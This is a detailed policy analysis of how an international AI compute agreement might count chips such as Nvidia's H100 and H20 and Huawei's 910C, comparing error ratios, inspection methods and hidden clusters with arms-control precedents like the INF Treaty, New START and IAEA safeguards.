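A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of one or two operations per byte for this second phase with a single user, and a higher figure when operators serve many users together.

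A chip can work no faster than its arithmetic units allow, and no faster than its memory can supply them:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The H20's memory can keep its arithmetic units fully busy on tasks that need at least 74 operations per byte. For the H100, the threshold is about 590. The table applies the formula to both chips, with rates in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

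| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 | Error ratio if an H20 counts as 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37 | 44 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| 74 | 248 | 296 | 1.19 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 670 | 296 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| 590 or more | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

The H20 is faster below 74 operations per byte because its memory is faster. The two chips are equally fast at about 88 operations per byte, and above that the H100's lead grows until it is nearly seven times as fast.

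The first row is a realistic case. Liu calculated how 16 H20s would run a model like DeepSeek's V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, for 64 users with about 8,000 tokens of text each. To generate one more token for every user, each chip would need at least 19.7 milliseconds to read its memory but only 3.0 milliseconds for arithmetic. Faster arithmetic units would save almost no time, because the chip can do the arithmetic while it reads memory.

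The H20 is much slower than the H100 at reading prompts, however. On Liu's figures, 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to read a prompt of 8,192 tokens, and 16 H100s would need about 38, so an H20 is again equivalent to 0.15 of an H100. This phase uses little memory bandwidth. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured an Nvidia A100 reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens and found that about 97% of its memory bandwidth was unused.

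### How good is the 20% figure?

IFP took the figure from an industry newsletter article, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which put the H20 "over 20% faster". The article appeared in November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the chip but had not started mass production, so the figure cannot describe chips in ordinary service. The figure is also almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths (4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19) and may be little more than that.

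Other evidence supports the mechanism rather than the exact number. Liu measured 81% of the rated memory bandwidth and 89% of the peak 8-bit rate on a cluster of H20s, so the ratings are fairly close to what the hardware can do, but he calculated his serving times rather than measuring them. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that Intel's Gaudi 2, running a small model, generated text about as fast as an H100 despite a much lower peak rate. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with nearly a fifth of its processing cores removed and found that text generation slowed by only about 2%.

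Bandwidth can also be a poor guide to speed. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed several chips serving one user at a time. The H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth would allow, while Nvidia's much cheaper L4 reached 35% to 81%. The 20% advantage is therefore most plausible for a service that has many users on each chip but stays below about 74 operations per byte.

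It also applies only to writing. A chip that handles whole requests must also read the prompts, and the H20 loses far more time reading than it gains writing. Zuo and colleagues cite published results in which an H100 reads 6,288 tokens per second and writes 2,172. The next table assumes that an H20 reads at 0.15 times the H100's reading speed and writes at 1.2 times its writing speed, and that neither speed changes with the length of the text.

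| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | H100 time (chip-seconds) | H20 time (chip-seconds) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.77 | 4.44 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2.54 | 5.91 | 0.43 |
| 1,024 | 12,288 | 5.82 | 5.80 | 1.00 |

On these assumptions an H20 matches an H100 only when the model writes about 12 tokens for every token it reads. A model that reasons at length before it answers might do that, but one that summarises documents would not. Operators can store the results of earlier prompts and reuse them. DeepSeek reported doing so for 56.3% of prompt tokens, and at that rate an H20 would match an H100 at about five tokens written for every prompt token.

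In training, as in reading a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, so IFP says the H100 is much better than the H20 for a model's initial training. But IFP adds that developers increasingly use inference to improve their models, both by generating training data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A low score for the H20 would therefore understate its value for developing models as well as for serving customers.

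### A score for computation, memory and links

IFP recommended in 2025 that the US government add memory bandwidth to its export criteria. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 does set thresholds for both memory and processing, according to CNAS. Thresholds only sort chips into permitted and restricted ones, however, whereas a counting rule has to turn the ratings into a single number. The simplest way is to divide each rating by the H100's and take the average:

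combined score = (TPP ratio + memory bandwidth ratio + link speed ratio) ÷ 3

- H100: (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 1.00
- H20: (0.15 + 1.19 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 0.78
- 910C: (0.76 + 0.96 + 0.89) ÷ 3 = 0.87

The fleet then counts as 10,000 + 15,600 + 8,700 = 34,300 H100-equivalents.

The hardware doesn't require equal weights, or even an average. If negotiators multiplied the three ratios and took the cube root, the H20's score would fall to 0.56 and the 910C's would barely change, to 0.86. That would lower the total for the H20s in this fleet by 4,400 H100-equivalents. The choice of formula matters most for chips whose three ratios differ widely, which are the chips the extra ratings were meant to handle.

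The formula can greatly overrate a chip with an extreme design. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for generating text, with a memory bandwidth of about 150 terabytes per second, some 45 times the H100's. Bandwidth alone would make it count as 15 H100s. But it has only half a gigabyte of memory, so an owner would need more than 1,300 of them to hold a model of 671 billion parameters at one byte each, compared with nine H100s. The formula omits memory capacity, and adding it would require negotiators to agree on another weight.

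Link speeds are also open to dispute. Nvidia's figure of 900 gigabytes per second for the H100 adds together 450 in each direction, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out, while Zuo and colleagues quote Huawei's links in one direction only. Comparing the two figures without adjusting for this would make Huawei's ratio look half as large as it should. The rating also doesn't measure how many chips a fast link can reach. Zuo and colleagues report that in Huawei's 384-chip system, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below that within a server. In most clusters the drop is much larger.

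To apply the combined score, inspectors would have to examine cables and switches as well as chips, because an owner can install a chip without using all its links. The owner would therefore disclose its network layout, and a specialist could infer from it what kind of work the cluster suits. The inspectors would still not know how well the software uses the hardware.

### Testing a sample of chips

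A tested score is based on a chip's measured performance instead of its rated performance. Inspectors pick chips at random, run an agreed task on them and divide their speed by an H100's. The January 2026 export rule similarly requires a third-party laboratory in the United States to test chips before they go to China. That test checks that a chip matches its licence application, whereas a treaty test would have to measure how much work the chip can do.

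One chip is rarely enough for such a test. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of Huawei's chips, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to write responses. Inspectors who wanted to repeat the experiment would have to take over part of a working data centre. They could use DeepSeek-R1, which is public, instead of the owner's models, but they would see the owner's network and perhaps the software that makes its chips fast.

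The negotiators would also have to agree on every setting. In the same study, the same Huawei chip generated between 538 and 2,733 tokens per second. It was slowest when users had to receive each new token within 15 milliseconds, and fastest with a limit of 50 milliseconds and shorter texts. The choice of settings could change a chip's raw result fivefold, though the H100's result would change too.

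In this illustration, the agreed task is to read 4,096 tokens and write 4,096, with each type of chip working alone. No laboratory has run this test on all three types, so the scores come from published figures and calculations. The H20 scores 0.43, as in the table of requests above. The 910C scores 0.90, because Zuo and colleagues report that it reaches 90% of the H100's speed at reading prompts and 89% at writing.

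- 10,000 H100s × 1.00 = 10,000
- 20,000 H20s × 0.43 = 8,600
- 10,000 910Cs × 0.90 = 9,000
- total = 27,600 H100-equivalents

Huawei has a commercial interest in a high score. Its engineers also compared their own results with figures other teams had published for Nvidia's chips, and the tests used different numbers of simultaneous users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100. At that score, Huawei's 10,000 chips would count as 6,000 instead of 9,000.

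The H20's score also depends on which task the testers run. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 reached 0.71 of an H100's score on a general computing benchmark unrelated to language models.

Under a limit, an owner would want its chips to look slow. It could install poor software for the inspection and better software afterwards. Liu's calculations suggest that rearranging how 16 H20s divide a model among them could raise the number of users they can serve at once from about 70 to about 644. Inspectors would need their own tuned software for each type of chip, or a reliable estimate of the best possible result. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the open problems, and some of their other checks would require trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure.

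### Four totals for the same chips

The table compares the four totals with estimates of what the fleet can do, all in H100-equivalents. The estimate for writing text counts each H20 as 1.2 H100s and each 910C as 0.89. The training estimate uses rated arithmetic speeds because comparable measurements are lacking.

| | H100s | H20s | 910Cs | Total | Error ratio, writing text | Error ratio, training |
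|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| TPP count | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,600 | 20,600 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Combined score | 10,000 | 15,600 | 8,700 | 34,300 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| Tested score | 10,000 | 8,600 | 9,000 | 27,600 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Estimated capability, writing text | 10,000 | 24,000 | 8,900 | 42,900 | | |
| Estimated capability, training | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,600 | 20,600 | | |

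The crudest rule comes closest for writing text, but only because it counts the H20s too low and the 910Cs too high, and these errors partly cancel. With 40,000 B200s, the count would stay the same but the error ratio would rise to about 2.4. The TPP count looks perfect for training because both figures come from the same ratings. If the 910C trains at 0.6 of an H100's speed, the ratio falls to 0.92.

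The tested score falls between the two capabilities because it mixes reading and writing. Any single score for an H20 will be too low for one use or too high for another, since the chip is worth 0.15 of an H100 at some tasks and about 1.2 H100s at others.

Owners can also get more from a mixed fleet than the sum of its scores by having one group of chips read the prompts and another write the answers. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* lists three partnerships or product lines that adopted this division in 2026, including Nvidia's pairing of its Rubin and Groq chips. If the H20s in this fleet only wrote answers, they would do the work of 24,000 H100s, and the other chips could do all the reading and the rest of the writing. The whole fleet would then be worth about 43,000 H100s on the test task instead of 27,600, ignoring the overhead of moving data between the groups. A table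 of fixed scores cannot reflect that H20s are worth more to an owner that also has H100s.

### The case for counting chips, and the case for testing them

Supporters of a plain chip count can argue that precision about declared chips is wasted while many others are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million, or 22%, probably belong to known smaller firms, but a government could hide a large fleet among them. Inspectors who spend their time measuring memory bandwidth are not looking for hidden chips. A count also needs very little from the owner, so governments that would refuse to let a rival test their computers might accept it. Once the parties agree on what a chip is and which types to include, they have little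 left to dispute. New START's bomber rule worked on the same basis.

The argument for testing is that governments would sign such an agreement to restrain what AI developers can do. Under a TPP count, an owner could acquire the text-writing capacity of 24,000 H100s while using up only 3,000 of its allowance, so a rival that understood the hardware would have no reason to feel protected. Even a better formula could not be trusted without tests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared an H100 with Nvidia's cheaper L40S on a small model writing 32 texts at once in 32-bit arithmetic. The L40S was faster because the job was too small to use the H100's full capacity. A formula based on the chips' data sheets would have ranked the H100 higher, since it has more than twice the memory bandwidth.

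Testing would work best with two limits, one for training and one for inference. An H20 would count as 0.15 toward the training limit and about 1.2 toward the inference limit, so neither figure would have to represent both uses. Inspectors would have to run more tests, and negotiators would have to agree on two limits instead of one.

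## How much inaccuracy an agreement can tolerate

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks opened, told the Senate that if the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to find out early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

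A counting rule can fail this standard even if everyone obeys it. A party that gains capability by owning under-counted chips breaks no rule, so its rival has no violation to detect or protest.

### What counted as significant

The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) reproduces a speech in which Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, but the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access. He argued that a few hidden missiles would not matter, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed.

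That argument is weaker for chips, because a hidden AI cluster needs no flight tests or troops, and its owner can use it indoors from the first day.

A real case soon arose under the INF Treaty. In 1990 American officials learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet-made SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty abolished. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and the United States called this a probable violation. The three countries' 72 missiles equaled about 4% of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union had destroyed under the treaty by May 1991. American officials kept pressing for the 72 to be destroyed but told the Senate that they did not want to delay START I over them.

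In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added the criterion that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. For chips, such a pattern might be an owner keeping many separate groups of chips, each just below the size that inspectors monitor.

### The worst-counted chip

A party that chooses its own fleet can spend its whole allowance on the type of chip with the largest error ratio, so:

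largest real capability = cap × largest error ratio among the permitted chips

A mixed fleet always has less than this, because its overall error ratio is the average of its chips' ratios, weighted by the share of the allowance each type uses. That average describes a party's current fleet but is a poor guide to the fleet it could buy.

The hypothetical fleet of H100s, H20s and 910Cs shows the difference. Under a TPP count, its total was 20,600 H100-equivalents, and its error ratio for writing text was 2.08. Suppose the cap were also 20,600. The H20's ratio for writing text is 8, so the owner could replace the whole fleet with about 137,000 H20s and write as much text as 164,800 H100s. That is nearly four times what the original fleet could write, but the counted total would be the same. Getting near that maximum might take years, because the owner would have to find that many H20s and the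 electricity to run them.

Negotiators therefore gain most by correcting the worst score. If they raised the H20's score from 0.15 to 1.2, the largest remaining ratio for writing text would be the 910C's, at 0.89 ÷ 0.76 = 1.17. The maximum capacity of any fleet under the cap would then fall from the equivalent of 164,800 H100s to about 24,100. More exact scores for the other chips would make almost no difference while the H20's score remained wrong.

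The correction disadvantages an owner that wants the chips for training. At a score of 1.2, the 20,000 H20s would use up 24,000 of the allowance but do the training work of only 3,000 H100s, an error ratio of 0.125. Over-counting denies the owner use that the agreement was meant to permit, while under-counting reduces the other side's security. Over-counts are easier to correct, because the owner knows what its chips can do and has every reason to complain about a high score but none to mention a low one.

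If the other side can say how much real capability it would accept, the formula gives the error that the rule may contain:

tolerable error ratio = largest acceptable real capability ÷ cap

If the cap were 100,000 H100-equivalents and a rival would accept 150,000, no permitted chip could have a ratio above 1.5. The TPP count would fail this test for writing text, because a single chip would exceed that limit.

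### Turning an error into time

Nitze's standard also requires enough time to respond. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a calculation of how much time a counting error would take away, because it limits the size of training runs as well as the speed of unmonitored groups of chips, which may not exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The draft defines the unit by the SXM version of the H100. It has three limits on training:

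- 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors
- 10²³ FLOP, the most that anyone may spend on further training of a model that predates the agreement
- 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling for any training run

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. The limits work together, since a group small enough to escape monitoring should be too slow to reach the ceiling in a practical time. Assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and that the owner achieves 50% utilization:

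- speed of the group: 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- time to the ceiling: 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

If the rule under-counts the chips, the group is faster than it looks and the time shrinks in proportion.

| Error ratio | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 4.8 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 7 days | 2.4 months | 2 years |
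| 8 | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |

Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching the ceiling takes two years with an exact count, because they assume the owner trains with 8-bit numbers. This roughly doubles the training speed and would halve every time in the table.

The tolerable error then depends on how quickly the parties can act:

tolerable error ratio = time to the limit with an exact count ÷ time needed to detect and respond

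Suppose the parties need a year to discover and stop a forbidden run. The agreement could then tolerate a rule that under-counts by a factor of four if the owner used 16-bit numbers, but only by a factor of two if it used 8-bit numbers. The limit on further training is much tighter. Sixteen correctly counted H100s would reach it in under five months, so a party that needed a year to respond would be too late even with a perfect rule.

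### What the example leaves out

The calculation does not include a source for an error ratio of 8. The H20 has a ratio of 8 for writing text, but the ceiling applies to training, where its ratio is about 1. A correctly rated chip cannot exceed its peak, so if the H100 runs at 50% of its peak, another chip with the same TPP can be at most twice as fast. A ratio of 8 in training would require a cruder mistake, such as a rule that counted every chip equally even when some models were much faster.

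The draft also sets a limit on memory. A group needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Scher and colleagues included memory to hinder training spread over many small groups, though they consider it less important than speed. The memory limit would still remove most of the H20's under-count for writing text. The table applies the draft's limits to the chips from the earlier example and gives text-writing capacity in H100s.

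| Chip | Largest unmonitored group, speed limit only | Text-writing capacity | Largest unmonitored group, both limits | Text-writing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 127 | 13 | 15.6 |
| 910C | 21 | 19 | 10 | 8.9 |

Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit allows its owner at most 13 chips. The 910C has even more memory but lacks the H20's advantage in writing text. The memory limit would leave a 910C owner with less than half of what the speed limit alone would allow.

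Several small groups might also share one training run. Eight groups of 16 would reach the ceiling as quickly as one group with an error ratio of 8, if the connections between them did not slow the work. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one group, but nobody would monitor groups that small. If the eight groups also had an error ratio of 2, they would reach the ceiling in three months.

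Finally, few owners would start a run that takes four years. Better training methods would let them reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling protects less over time, even if the chip count is exact.

### Chips outside the count

So far every chip has been either declared or small enough to be exempt. Hidden chips add to a party's capability whatever the rule says about the others:

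largest total capability = cap × largest error ratio + undeclared capability

Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mix of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That million includes chips of different speeds, and a chip without a known owner is not necessarily hidden.

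The location of a chip may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% or so of the world total, although it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The next table combines their account of what is visible with the earlier assumptions about speed.

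| Hidden H100s | Power (megawatts) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.6 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 | 23 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 100 | under 6 hours | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |

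A site just too small for satellites to detect could therefore pass the ceiling in less than three days. A counting error that cuts a small group's time from four years to two matters little by comparison. The satellite figure is uncertain because it rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

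A more exact rule can still be worth having, but only within a certain range. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the other side could accept a real total of 300,000. Suppose also that a crude rule has a largest error ratio of 2 and a more exact rule has a largest error ratio of 1.1.

| Undeclared chips that inspectors cannot rule out (H100-equivalents) | Largest total, crude rule | Largest total, better rule | Effect of the better rule |
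|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 250,000 | 160,000 | None: both totals are acceptable |
| 150,000 | 350,000 | 260,000 | Makes the total acceptable |
| 250,000 | 450,000 | 360,000 | None: both totals are too high |

The better rule changes the outcome only if the undeclared stock could be between 100,000 and 190,000 H100-equivalents. Below that range the crude rule is good enough, and above it the parties would do better to put their effort into searching for undeclared chips. If a million H100-equivalents could be missing, no improvement to the rule would make a cap of 100,000 work. But with a cap of 10 million, the better rule would lower the largest declared capability by 9 million, far more than the missing million could add.

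The INF Treaty had the simplest possible count, because the permitted number of missiles was zero, but its critics questioned how many the Soviet Union already had. The Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20s, the main missile at issue. According to a February 1988 newspaper report in the same CIA file, Pentagon officials met to settle a dispute over the true number, and some critics believed the treaty would let Moscow keep a substantial secret force. The Soviet Union later destroyed 654 SS-20s, which was consistent with its declaration but could not show that there had never been any others.

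*New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) describes how naval agreements between the world wars limited the tonnage of warships as well as their number. Tonnage is a more informative measure of a fleet than the number of ships, but the treaties provided no reliable way to check it. Japan and Germany built ships well above their permitted tonnage, helped by the other parties' reluctance to enforce the limits. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, by contrast, mostly counted launchers and large radars, which satellites could see. When the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States noticed, and years of pressure led the Soviet Union to dismantle it.

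### A tolerance stated in kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its threshold, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency pairs this with a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

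| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |

Together the two figures express the same standard as Nitze's. Inspectors try to detect the loss of a significant quantity before the state could use it, so they need to check plutonium metal more often than low-enriched uranium. The conversion times are deliberately cautious, because they assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and made the other parts of the bomb.

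Measurement error limits how accurately inspectors can account for nuclear material. They can count fuel rods, but in a plant that handles powders and liquids they have to compare the operator's records with what they can measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Much of it may be measurement error or residue in pipes, but the IAEA lists hiding a theft within it as a known method of concealment. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Reducing it to one significant quantity would require measurements accurate to 0.1%.

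A long-standing criticism is that the significant quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the 8 kg that the IAEA uses. The IAEA's definition partly answers this by allowing for material that a state would lose in processing and manufacture. That is more convincing for a state making its first bomb than for an experienced one, which would waste less and need less. The quantity is also a planning figure rather than a permitted loss, and the agency may treat the sudden removal of a smaller amount as seriously if it is a large part of a plant's stock. But a smaller quantity would not improve measurements, and at 4 kg the plant in the example would have to measure to within 0.05%.

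An AI agreement could state its tolerance in a similar way, as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run before anyone stopped them. With the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and the same assumptions about speed, the illustrative quantities would be:

- about 63 H100s, if the parties need a year to detect and respond
- about 257, if they need 90 days
- about 770, if they need 30 days

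The draft would also have parties update their registers of monitored chips every 90 days. In the list, faster detection that cuts the response time from a year to 90 days quadruples the tolerable number of hidden chips. Four unmonitored groups of 16 would exceed the one-year quantity if their owner could make them work together. The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material. A state can remove small amounts until they add up to a significant quantity, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

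### Why low caps leave less room for error

Lowenthal noted that undetected cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. He did not think anyone could say precisely how many extra weapons would upset the balance. That number depends partly on the size of the remaining forces and partly on how governments perceive them.

His example is an Ohio-class submarine carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads each. Its 192 warheads would be 3% of START I's limit of 6,000, 12% of New START's 1,550, and 64% of a hypothetical limit of 300. A mistake about one submarine would hardly have mattered under START I, but under the lowest limit it could decide which side was ahead.

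The same reasoning applies to chips if what each side fears is falling behind. Suppose that a party could accept a rival with up to twice the capability that the cap allows. Dividing the earlier formula by the cap gives:

tolerable error ratio = 2 − (undeclared capability ÷ cap)

If inspectors cannot rule out 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, the result depends heavily on the cap.

| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Tolerable error ratio |
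|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 |
| 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

At the highest cap, the hidden chips are negligible, and the agreement can tolerate a rule that under-counts by nearly a factor of two. At a cap of 10,000, the hidden chips use up the whole margin, so the agreement can tolerate no under-counting, and below that cap even an exact rule would not be enough.

If the parties instead fear a fixed amount of capability, such as enough to train a dangerous model, a lower cap leaves more room for error because it is further below the danger level. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals from 2025 that set the danger level much higher than Scher and colleagues do. The table shows how long a cluster just small enough to avoid licensing or monitoring would take to reach each proposal's ceiling, again at 50% utilization.

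| Proposal | Speed limit (FLOP per second) | Training ceiling (FLOP) | Time with an exact count | Time with an error ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 6 months |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | 63 years | 8 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁷ | 630 years | 79 years |

The last two proposals have the same ceiling, but *A Narrow Path* has a speed limit ten times lower and so tolerates ten times as much error. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest speed limit but tolerate the least error, because their ceiling is a thousand times lower. The higher ceiling in the other two proposals permits far larger training runs, which Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

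Scher and colleagues accept that their limit for unmonitored groups might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. That would double the time an unmonitored group would need to reach the ceiling, and so double the error the rule could tolerate. The parties would also have to find and monitor groups half as large, when the draft already describes finding groups larger than 16 as likely to be challenging.

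## Who gains from a biased rule

Suppose two countries have 3,000 warheads each, and a rule counts both forces at half their real size. A limit of 1,500 then lets each country keep all 3,000, the same result as an exact count with a limit of 3,000. If the rule halves only the first country's count, that country still keeps 3,000, but the other must give up half. A counting error therefore changes the balance between the parties only if it affects them unequally.

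To test a rule for bias, negotiators can count both forces under it and compare the ratio of the counts with the ratio of real capabilities:

bias = (A's count ÷ B's count) ÷ (A's real capability ÷ B's real capability)

A rule with a bias of 1 is neutral. If the bias is below 1, A looks weaker relative to B than it is, so A gains, and if it is above 1, B gains. In the example, the first country is A and the bias is 0.5. The bias equals B's error ratio divided by A's, so even large errors don't distort the balance if both sides have the same error ratio.

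The test has to cover planned forces as well as present ones, because a discount most benefits the party that intends to build more of the discounted item.

### Why Washington wanted bombers discounted

American negotiators defended the bomber discounts by arguing that the aircraft are slow and can be recalled. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), a history of the START talks, President Reagan told his National Security Council in 1982 that bombers took 12 hours to arrive. Their slowness makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, so a treaty meant to discourage such attacks could reasonably count them as carrying less than a full load.

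The discount also suited the United States' existing forces. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20% on submarines, while the United States had 24% on land-based missiles and 50% on submarines. That leaves 5% of Soviet warheads and 26% of American ones for bombers. If each side had 10,000 warheads, counting bomber weapons as half would reduce the American total to 8,700 and the Soviet total to 9,750. The American count would then be 89% of the Soviet one, a bias in America's favour.

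Cameron argues that Washington used the idea of "strategic stability" to gain an advantage. In Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 version, stability meant that neither side had much reason to strike first, because the other could survive an attack and retaliate. The Reagan administration applied the idea mainly to large Soviet land-based missiles, while playing down that its own new submarine and cruise missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

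The United States and the Soviet Union spent years bargaining over how many cruise missiles to count for each bomber that carried them. Soviet negotiators wanted to count every place a bomber could carry a missile, which gave 20 for a B-52. The United States proposed six per bomber and raised its offer to ten in 1988. Soviet negotiators said their Bear bomber could carry only six, although American officials believed it could carry 12 to 16.

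The rule favored the United States, though its limits were almost even. Up to 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft counted at half their capacity, which left at most 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet missiles uncounted. But the United States planned to deploy about 3,000 of these missiles, while an internal Soviet analysis projected only about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Counting them at half would therefore leave out 1,500 American missiles and 800 Soviet ones. Largely for this reason, the analysis estimated that the real totals under the 6,000-warhead limit would be 8,336 American and 7,380 Soviet warheads. The bias was again 0.89, but it appeared only in the planned forces.

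The American gain disappears if a bomber weapon is worth no more than the treaty counted it for, because the counted totals would then reflect the weapons' real worth. The American position on mobile land-based missiles is better evidence for Cameron's reading. These missiles are hard to destroy in a first strike, so the stability argument should have favoured them, but Washington proposed banning them, saying they were hard to count. In private, officials conceded that mobile missiles could be much more survivable than fixed ones and objected that the United States could not target them effectively. Moscow refused the ban and kept its mobile missiles.

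### The 2010 dispute over one warhead per bomber

The argument resumed over New START, whose bomber rule Kristensen called "fake" because it left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads out of the totals, together more than all the other nuclear powers had. Since the treaty had no separate ceiling for missile warheads, each country could use the room this left under the overall limit to put more warheads on fast missiles. Kristensen asked why, if the number of warheads counted per bomber had to be arbitrary, the negotiators had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12.

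The table gives a rough calculation of the effect that counting ten warheads per bomber would have had. It combines Kristensen's estimates with the figures of 60 American and 79 Russian nuclear bombers in *The “New START” Agreement* (Ford, 2010).

| | United States | Russia | Bias (US as A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real warheads, 2010 | 2,100 | 2,600 | |
| Count at one per bomber | 1,650 | 1,740 | 1.17 |
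| Cut needed to reach 1,550 | 100 | 190 | |
| Count at ten per bomber | 2,190 | 2,450 | 1.11 |
| Cut needed to reach 1,550 | 640 | 900 | |

Both versions favour Russia by a similar margin. Choosing one rather than ten mainly spared each government several hundred further cuts.

American officials said they had been ready to count real bomber loads, but that Russia had refused to let inspectors into its storage bunkers. Pavel Podvig, on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, doubted that secrecy was the reason, since a figure of ten per bomber would not have required inspections either. He suggested that Russia was worried about missiles. If bombers had been counted in full, the United States would have had to cut another 400 warheads, probably by taking them off submarine missiles, and it could later have put them back. Russia had consistently pressed for fewer launchers or, failing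 that, a higher warhead limit. Podvig was not sure the bomber rule itself had gained Russia anything.

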